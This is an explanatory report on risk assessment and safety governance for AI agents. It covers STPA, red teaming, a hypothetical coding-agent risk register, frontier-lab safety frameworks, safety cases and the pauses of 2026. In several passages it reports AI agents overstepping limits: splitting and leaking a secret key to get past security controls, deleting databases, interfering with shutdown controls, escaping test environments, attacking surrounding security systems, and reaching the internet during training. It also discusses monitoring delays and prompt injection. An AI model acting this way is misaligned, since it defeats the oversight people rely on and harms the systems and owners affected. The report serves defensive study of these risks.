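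Expert elicitation is more useful for estimating likelihood than for finding new scenarios. In the Delphi technique, experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. An organiser shares the answers without names, and the experts revise theirs, usually over two to four rounds. For short-term forecasts, this tends to be more accurate than averaging individual guesses or holding an ordinary group discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios for American mental health care would occur over 30 years. That is encouraging, but the organisers had supplied the scenarios, and a panel can't estimate the likelihood of a scenario that nobody has raised.

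### System-theoretic process analysis

An AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to harm, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which aviation and car companies already use, is meant for such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control, where "control" covers any instruction or limit that a person or a machine imposes on something else. Mylius describes four stages:

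1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Slides published by USENIX (2025), a computing association, give the example of an online service that is returning errors. It may not have cost anyone anything yet, so there is still time to act.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
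3. Take each instruction and consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out why each of these could happen.

The safety team might never tell the coding agent to stop, might stop it halfway through a database update and leave the data corrupted, might stop it too late, or might let it resume before anyone has found the fault. Carlucci and colleagues examined the late shutdown and identified two likely causes that testing the model alone would not reveal: the company's decision procedure takes too long, or the warning gets stuck in a queue. They found in public sources a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent can do a great deal.

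They also checked whether published safety frameworks describe complete lines of control. They found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to reduce or pause it. Companies may well have assigned these powers internally without publishing that they did.

The other method is to look for ways ordinary work can weaken good safeguards. Exceptions to the permission rules pile up, staff switch off alerts that never seem to reveal a problem, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken oversight. A new model can have the same effect immediately, because the company tuned its monitoring to the old one. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, so they may confirm the explanation instead of checking the work.

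These findings are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data and did not confirm that any of these problems occur at a real developer. They also note that other analysts using the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards.

Doshi and colleagues turned the results of their calendar agent analysis into rules that software can enforce. One rule blocks any email containing information that is private from its recipient. Another requires the agent to email every attendee after it changes an event. In a formal model of the system, an automated search quickly found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them. The result is preliminary. It comes from a simplified model, not a working product, and it depends on someone having correctly labelled the data as private. Doshi and colleagues also chose an agent with a single job because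 it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one, which would be a serious difficulty for the coding agent.

STPA's inventors claim that it identifies more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett consider this contested, because STPA may just identify different causes. None of the three studies that applied STPA to AI agents compared it with another technique given the same amount of time. Because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie diagram. This puts one bad event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with the safeguards in between. A company can then use STPA for the parts that turn out to be complicated.

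### Red teaming, incidents and near misses

Red teaming is another name for the adversarial testing that the EU AI Act requires for the most advanced models. Koessler and Schuett leave it out of their review because it is an established technique from information security, but *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends using open-ended red teaming, alongside the research literature, to identify risks from which to build scenarios. The testing needs to be open-ended because checking whether the agent refuses 200 known bad requests only measures how often it refuses them. To find new scenarios, the company could give testers a sealed copy of a realistic office network with some fake passwords planted in it, and two weeks to try anything they like. The testers should also assign the agent ordinary work and read the full record of what it did, because some of the worst behaviour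 may occur when nobody is attacking it.

Software can now do part of this work. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generated scenarios automatically and ran agents based on 12 models through them. The agents did relatively well where the boundary was clear, for example when they had no authority to make a decision. They were weaker at keeping to their goal and judging risks over a long task. AI models graded the results, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but the pattern suggests red teams should spend much of their time on long tasks. Even a good red team will miss slow organisational changes, such as permission exceptions building up, because two weeks of testing can't reproduce them.

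Past incidents are the best evidence that a scenario is realistic. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions and interference with shutdown controls. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes another collection, intended to help prevent repeated failures. In one case ITWeb describes, an OpenAI agent trying to obtain another team's work split a secret access key into pieces to get past security controls, then published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A developer can turn this case into a scenario by asking which secrets its own agent can see, where the agent can publish, and whether the filters would detect part of a key.

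Incident records can also correct a list of risks drawn from research papers. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined papers and incidents involving coding agents and identified 33 types of risk, 14 of them previously undocumented. The most common failure was an agent breaking a constraint or instruction, which appeared in 221 incidents (40.4% of the total) but only two papers. Older worries, such as leaks of training data, appeared in more papers than incidents.

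Near misses are more frequent than disasters, and only the company can see most of them. If the coding agent tries a supplier's password that expired last week, nobody outside the company will hear of it. Only the expiry date prevented a break-in, so the scenario belongs on the list. Staff must be able to report such cases without fear of blame, and someone must have time to read the reports. Google investigates incidents with CAST, a companion method to STPA, according to an article its engineers wrote for USENIX.

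### A register for the coding agent

A register lists the scenarios with their estimates and owners. All the figures in this one are invented and based on a million runs a year, including the company's own tests.

| Scenario | Times it starts each year | Share ending in harm | Harmful events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year | Owner and next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a credential it finds to enter another company's system | 10 | 20% | 2 | $3 million | $6 million | Head of security, 15 January |
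| During a hacking test, the agent gets out of the test environment and into real systems | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | $20 million | $4 million | Head of testing, before the next such test |
| A criminal uses the agent to break into a victim's network | 20 | 10% | 2 | $1 million | $2 million | Head of misuse monitoring, 1 February |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make the agent send out a customer's private code | 200 | 5% | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Head of product security, 1 February |
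| The agent deletes a customer's live database while tidying up files | 50 | 10% | 5 | $200,000 | $1 million | Head of engineering, 1 March |
| A user accepts insecure code without reading it, and attackers exploit it | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million | Head of product, 1 March |

In the credential scenario, the agent attempts a break-in once in every 100,000 runs, so a million runs a year produce 10 attempts. If 20% succeed, there are 2 break-ins a year, and at $3 million each the expected annual loss is $6 million. This includes harm to the other company as well as the developer's own costs. The developer must calculate separately how much to spend on reducing the loss.

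The attempt rate is the least reliable number. Suppose the company runs 30,000 realistic trials and sees no attempts. By a standard statistical rule, it can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, there could still be 100 attempts, 20 break-ins and $60 million in losses a year. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no attempts. Records from real use help, but one year without break-ins is weak evidence of safety, because even with an average of two independent break-ins a year, about one year in seven would have none.

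For some scenarios, even a rough number would be misleading. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards because the data on frequency and consequences are not public. They leave the ranking to someone inside a company with access to its records. When likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest assessing vulnerability instead, meaning how well existing safeguards would cope if the scenario began. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) still uses numerical estimates, but comes with a workbook and guidance on documenting the assessors' reasoning. Recording the reasoning is useful with or without numerical estimates, because the next reviewer can see which assumptions no longer hold.

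Severity also depends on more than money. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem beforehand. By those criteria, the leak of private code might rank higher than its $1.5 million figure suggests, because nobody can recall code that strangers have copied, whereas a customer can restore a deleted database from a backup.

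Ranking by expected loss puts the credential scenario first. The escape from a hacking test comes second because it would happen only about once in five years, but it would be by far the worst single event. A company that could not survive a $20 million loss should deal with the escape first. The level of detail can also distort the ranking. If an analyst split the credential scenario into ten, one for each type of credential, each might have an expected loss of only $600,000, and all ten would drop to the bottom of the register. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise describing risks at a consistent level of detail.

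Each scenario's owner should be a named person who can act on it, such as the head of security, who can restrict the agent's network access. A risk analyst can usually only recommend that restriction. Scenarios that depend on fast-changing facts should have earlier review dates. Koessler and Schuett suggest updating lists of risk types every three or six months, and assessing risks before training, fine-tuning and release.

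Some changes should prompt a review of the register, even if none is scheduled. A new model may try credentials more often or be better at using them to gain access. A new tool can add whole scenarios, for example if the company lets its coding agent buy cloud servers. New users matter too. If the company offers schools an agent designed for professional programmers, its users there will make different mistakes.

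### Staff, time and outside help

The best published figure for how much work a serious exercise takes comes from a Google study of an online service's reliability, not of AI. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the service and found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" meant half-time, the study took about five months of one person's work. This was Google's own account of a successful pilot, so other companies may not get the same results.

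Mylius proposes a similar trial for AI developers. One or two people would analyze a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare their results with what the company's existing methods had found. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. The company would record the hours spent and the new scenarios found, then decide whether to continue.

The other techniques vary widely in the time and labor they require. Koessler and Schuett describe fishbone and bow tie diagrams as simple and relatively quick. A Delphi exercise can take from a couple of days to several months. Building a list of risk types from scratch is slow, and Google DeepMind's list for language models had 23 authors.

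For the invented coding agent, a first exercise might need two analysts at half-time for five months (about 100 working days), a two-day workshop for 12 people (24 days), and two outside red teamers for four weeks (40 days). At an assumed $2,000 a day, those 164 days would cost about $330,000, not counting computing or fixing the problems the exercise finds. Koessler and Schuett warn that acting on the results may be harder and more expensive than the assessment itself.

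Outsiders are most useful where the company's staff lack experience, such as in how criminal gangs operate. They often need confidential information to do the work well. Some will refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company may not trust even those who sign with its most sensitive details.

AI models can reduce the labour. Carlucci and colleagues had one model suggest reasons for each unsafe instruction and another sort them into groups, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analysis and finds new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the results, or a report released with unresolved errors. The methods may also become cheaper. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers explain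 that Google is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. They also say that it can reveal design flaws before anyone has written code, when changes are cheapest.

### Scenarios that nobody thought of

The main objection to these methods is that no list can include a scenario nobody has imagined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises a version of this objection, noting that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance. That is easier for a reactor, which has a fixed design and known parts, than for an agent, which can invent a new way of doing its job on any run. The 14 undocumented risk types among coding agents suggest that lists do miss real risks.

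A developer can't foresee every dangerous scenario, and a claim to have done so isn't credible. But it can limit the damage from causes it hasn't thought of, for example by controlling which systems an agent can connect to. If a coding agent can contact only 50 approved addresses, most routes into other companies' systems are closed, whatever might lead it to misuse a password.

Such limits have to work outside the model, since an agent may ignore or misread an instruction. Doshi and colleagues want separate software to check every use of a tool before it happens. George Spafford, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITWeb that written policies "cannot physically stop an agent from making a destructive error". But an agent that can reach only 50 approved addresses will sometimes be unable to find the documentation it needs, and it could still publish secrets on an approved code-sharing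 site. The software that enforces the limits may also contain a flaw that nobody has thought of.

Engineers also leave margins of safety. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes building a system stronger than it needs to be, dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread, and designing it to fail safely. For the coding agent, developers could assume that it is better at hacking than any test has shown, give each customer's agent a separate account, and cut off the agent's network access whenever monitoring goes down. Deciding how large a margin should be is harder for software than for a steel beam, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the load the software must withstand.

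A staged release starts with a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. It catches common failures but often misses rare ones. If the first stage covers 10,000 runs, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs will almost certainly appear, but one that occurs once in 100,000 runs, like the credential attempt, has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The company would therefore probably expand the release before seeing the most expensive scenario in its register. Staged release also depends on someone reading the records closely enough to recognise a problem they weren't looking for.

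Even with these measures, the company needs a list of what could go wrong in order to decide which addresses to approve, which accounts to separate and what to watch for in the first 10,000 runs. But once new workshops mostly produce variations on old scenarios, the next month of work is probably better spent on tightening the agent's permissions.

### Signs of a bad exercise

A bad exercise can still produce a long and impressive document. One sign of a bad exercise is that the scenarios would fit any company's agent. Copying the 14 failure modes from *AgentDoG 1.5* into a spreadsheet is a reasonable start, but "tool misuse" becomes a scenario only when the writer specifies a tool the agent has and a person the misuse would hurt. To test for this, a reviewer can pick three entries at random and ask an engineer which permission each one depends on.

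Missing owners and dates are easy to spot. When an entry is assigned to "the safety team", often no one is actually responsible for it, and the same is true when its owner has left the company. The register should have been revised since the agent last received a new model or tool. If the company replaced the model in June and the estimates date from March, they describe the old model.

The most telling sign is that no scenario has ever changed a decision. Koessler and Schuett argue that risk assessment is only valuable if its results affect what the company does. A reviewer can therefore ask for the last three decisions that changed because of the register, such as removing a tool, narrowing a permission or delaying a launch. If there are none, the exercise probably took place after the important decisions, or the people who made them never read the register. Every scenario could already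 have been under control, but that would be surprising for a new kind of product.

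## Turning scenarios into tests, limits and decisions

A scenario can only change a decision if the company has settled beforehand what finding would stop the project and who must act on it. Frontier developers set this out in safety frameworks, which link a model's measured abilities to the safeguards it must have. In one scenario from the coding agent's register, the agent gets out of a hacking test and into real systems. Before that scenario can stop anything, the company needs five more things:

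1. An ability that the scenario depends on and that someone can measure. Here it is breaking out of sealed test software without human help.
2. A test of that ability. Testers might give the agent 50 sealed practice systems, each with a flaw that nobody has published.
3. A threshold, such as two break-outs in 50 attempts.
4. A safeguard that the company must have above the threshold, such as a test network with no connection to the internet.
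5. A named person who stops the tests if the safeguard isn't ready, and another who decides when they resume.

These numbers are invented. The company should choose its actual numbers before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to argue that one of the two break-outs was a fluke.

Most thresholds concern what a model can do, because that is easier to prove than what it will do. One genuine break-out shows that the agent has the ability, but measuring how often it would try this unprompted could take hundreds of thousands of runs, as with the credential scenario. Failed attempts are harder to interpret. An agent that fails all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, and an attacker with better tools might draw out more ability than the test did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single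 round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A prudent company sets its threshold somewhat below the level of ability it fears.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds, from High to Critical

OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In these areas it covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The worst of the six scenarios in the coding agent's register costs $20 million, so a company that had only thresholds like these would have no limit for any of them.

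In the cyber scenario, a malicious user, or the model acting on its own, breaks into well-protected systems. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

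At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset warning scores. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different functions. The group can ask for deeper testing by experts, and it weighs all the evidence, so a warning score does not decide the outcome by itself. The group also reviews a report on the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee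 oversees the decision.

In December 2025, Coulton (2025) wrote in *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg Government report, that OpenAI was already assuming new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Six months later, after testing an unreleased model called Astra for a few days, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical.

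OpenAI did not reach a firm conclusion until 1 September. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found working attacks on both. That is strong evidence of the ability, although two systems are not obviously the "many" that the definition requires. Given this doubt, OpenAI took the cautious option and treated Astra as meeting the definition.

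Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly stronger. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, including filters and account monitoring, still have to catch the remaining one request in about 12. Another test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms from the new safeguards may interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security, and that tasks running through OpenAI's programming interface will simply stop.

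Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule on halting is the hardest part to assess. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, still described that update as future work. By then the company had paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, but other Astra work continued. OpenAI could reply that it had provided the specification its framework called for by setting those requirements. An outsider has little way to check, because the company was writing the standard while the model was already in development.

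### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July and depends less on fixed thresholds than OpenAI's. The company publishes Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of those goals by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can track goals like these more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate", but Anthropic can miss one and still go ahead with a model.

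The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to spot models approaching them. Before release, a model that reaches one of these levels needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. The same rule also covers large-scale use inside the company when the level concerns abilities that could speed up AI research.

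| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A model reaches High or Critical in one of three areas | Leaders' judgement of the risk, informed by Risk Reports | A model reaches a critical capability level, or early-warning tests show it is close |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership; a separate trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | An internal governance body |
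| Is internal use covered? | Yes, if it is large-scale at High, and always at Critical | Yes, through Risk Reports | Large-scale use, for AI research abilities |
| Is training covered? | Security controls at High; full safeguards at Critical | Only if the company decides to delay it | Mainly through protection against theft of the model |
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical | A delay, if Anthropic leads the race and judges the danger serious | No release until the safety case is approved |

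OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the California and EU laws. It covers released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Readers who want to know what OpenAI has promised about internal use therefore have to consult both documents.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development. Those conditions have since diverged, mostly over how to respond to competitors. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, which may relax a safeguard if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and remain more protective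 than the rival.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of required protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with version 3.0 of the policy, which includes an appendix on competitors. The company now commits to a delay only if its leaders conclude both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the danger is serious.

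According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning is that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite added that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He or she also conceded that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

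Critics didn't accept that this was just a misunderstanding. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so. The critics seem to be right about the wording. The wider dispute is about whether a pause by one company reduces risk at all. If rivals would catch up within weeks, the old promise might have achieved little. But a close race is when a company is most tempted to cut corners on safety, and version 3.0 removes the commitment in that case.

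Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch. The report says Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any security incident. So a company can stop without a binding rule, but outsiders can't predict such a decision from its policy or tell what conditions would have to be met before training resumed.

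### Grades for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each company on all of them. For each of the 780 scores, they published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

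Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | What it covers | Median score | Score using the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the acceptable level of risk, and thresholds to match | 17% | 39% |
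| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making, independent challenge, audit and openness | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which fits Mylius's finding that frameworks mention no systematic method for identifying hazards. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A usable definition would give a severity and a probability, for example no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a billion-dollar accident. Without one, nobody can explain why the break-out test's threshold should be two successes rather than five. Protections against losing control of a model were also weak, and companies often described research plans instead of safeguards.

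Stelling and colleagues also object to phrases such as "may consider" in commitments on serious steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise. They also found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear justification.

The study graded published documents, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company works carelessly. A company with good unpublished procedures would lose marks, and no company would lose marks for ignoring its own framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether a commitment was present without assessing its quality. It may also be unfair to expect a young industry to match aviation. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss, because another AI company had already published each of the practices behind it.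 Anthropic's grade is for a policy it has since replaced.

### Safety cases before training

With a threshold, the developer can carry on unless a test finds danger. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the developer must show that going ahead is safe enough. Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anthropic expected that a complete safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

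Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that such a case can use. For the hacking test, the company could argue that the agent can't break out, that the network would contain it if it did, or that it wouldn't try. Two break-outs in 50 attempts would rule out the first argument. Similarly, from 1 September OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability to cause severe cyber harm, so it had to rely on containment, monitoring and the model's good behaviour.

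Engineers usually write safety cases for systems that are about to enter service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed extending the idea to development, including training. An agent can do harm before deployment because it already runs code and uses tools during training and testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. OpenAI's framework called for its full set of automated tests before deployment, with earlier checks only if the company thought them justified. The framework's strictest rules for development didn't apply to the models involved, because the first model OpenAI designated Critical was Astra, which had no part in the breach.

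OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways its pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before letting some staff use the model again.

On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three things:

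- Training should not reward the model for cheating, and developers should set limits on how often it may recognise that it is being tested before they block the run.
- Containment should keep the model from reaching outside systems, and developers should attack it themselves using partly trained versions of the model.
- Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

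OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that a case written before training describes a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from older models and forecasts. A sensible case would state the new model's assumed capabilities and would lapse if a test during training showed that the model had exceeded them.

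By 18 November, OpenAI had moved from a proposal to new processes. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among them. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and has decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

A safety case can still become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe. AI developers are tempted to make the same assumption when the launch date is already fixed, so someone outside the project needs to read the case looking for reasons to reject it.

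### Who can say no

Banks and other regulated companies often divide this job into three lines of defence. The people who run the work are responsible for its risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks whether both are following the rules. For the coding agent, the head of testing would be responsible for preventing a break-out. A chief risk officer's team would review the test plan and could refuse to approve it. Auditors might later pick ten past tests and check whether the network was disconnected each time. They would report to the board, so that the executives whose work they examine couldn't suppress the findings.

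The EU's Code of Practice describes a similar arrangement, but few companies had published such an arrangement by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic documented such a role in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

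OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does some of the second line's work, but it can only make recommendations, and it consists of company leaders. The framework doesn't bar them from judging projects they run. Under the November policy, safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open who decides whether a review happens.

In an emergency stop, speed matters more than the seniority of the person who orders it. Carlucci and colleagues found no published role with authority to pause an agent, but OpenAI has since described one. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports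 that in September an alert came within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A newer system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's Chinese technology report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It works through the systems that run the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own switch.

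Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it, because stopping for a false alarm delays work by a few hours, while restarting too soon could let an agent into somebody else's systems. A company can therefore let many people stop a run but require the risk function to approve the restart.

Staff need a way to object when these arrangements fail. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. California's SB 53 adds legal protection for employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers can't punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. The law gives other employees less protection, even though the first person to notice a problem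 may well be an engineer running an experiment.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and November 2026.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July breach; many were still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
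| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still among the models held back on 18 November |

The clearest case of safety requirements holding up a product is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's November policy cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI still released other models in the 6.1 series.

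OpenAI wrote in August that stopping had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity being monitored. On a hypothetical $100 million of such activity, that would be $20 million, and unlike the expense of a pause, it continues for as long as the monitoring does. Stopping also disrupted safety research, which used the same computer clusters. OpenAI limited the disruption by moving safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. A company that prepares secure systems for safety work in advance can pause its other work for longer.

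In its August and September posts, OpenAI describes the pauses as company decisions and names no person or committee. Under its framework, the leadership would normally decide after receiving a recommendation from the advisory group. If the group had asked for a longer pause and the leadership had refused, the public might not know. For an outsider judging whether the process works, a record of who recommended what would be more useful than another description of the safeguards.

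OpenAI also complained that pausing alone in September had put it at a disadvantage, and on 30 November it gave this as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building models beyond an agreed level of ability. The first threshold would concern whether they could still monitor a model reliably. This would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, provided that the companies could agree on a measure.

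OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

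## What companies spend, and how it can be measured

Frontier developers publish very little about what they spend on following their safety rules, although they write extensively about the rules themselves. The most informative figure so far comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July.

A safety share is the fraction of a company's compute, staff or money that goes to safety. Before comparing it with another figure, a reader needs to know what the company counted as safety work and what total it divided by, because either choice can double or halve the result.

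### Money, staff and compute

Money is the obvious measure because it puts salaries, processors and outside testers on one scale, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to get. Companies usually report one figure for research and development, which includes safety researchers' salaries without listing them separately. If a company delays a launch by a month for safety reasons, its accounts also don't record the lost sales as safety spending.

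A count of staff is a better measure of how much thought goes into the work, but job titles are a poor guide to who does it. An engineer who spends one day a week building sealed test systems does safety work under a product title, and a "safety" team may spend half its time making the model more pleasant to talk to. Staff counts also omit a growing share of the labour, which AI agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

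Compute is the easiest spending to measure, because data centres already record which jobs run on which chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database in which a company would log every job with its GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), the type of chip, the user, the model and the kind of work. A new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, so the company has to weight the hours by chip type before adding them up.

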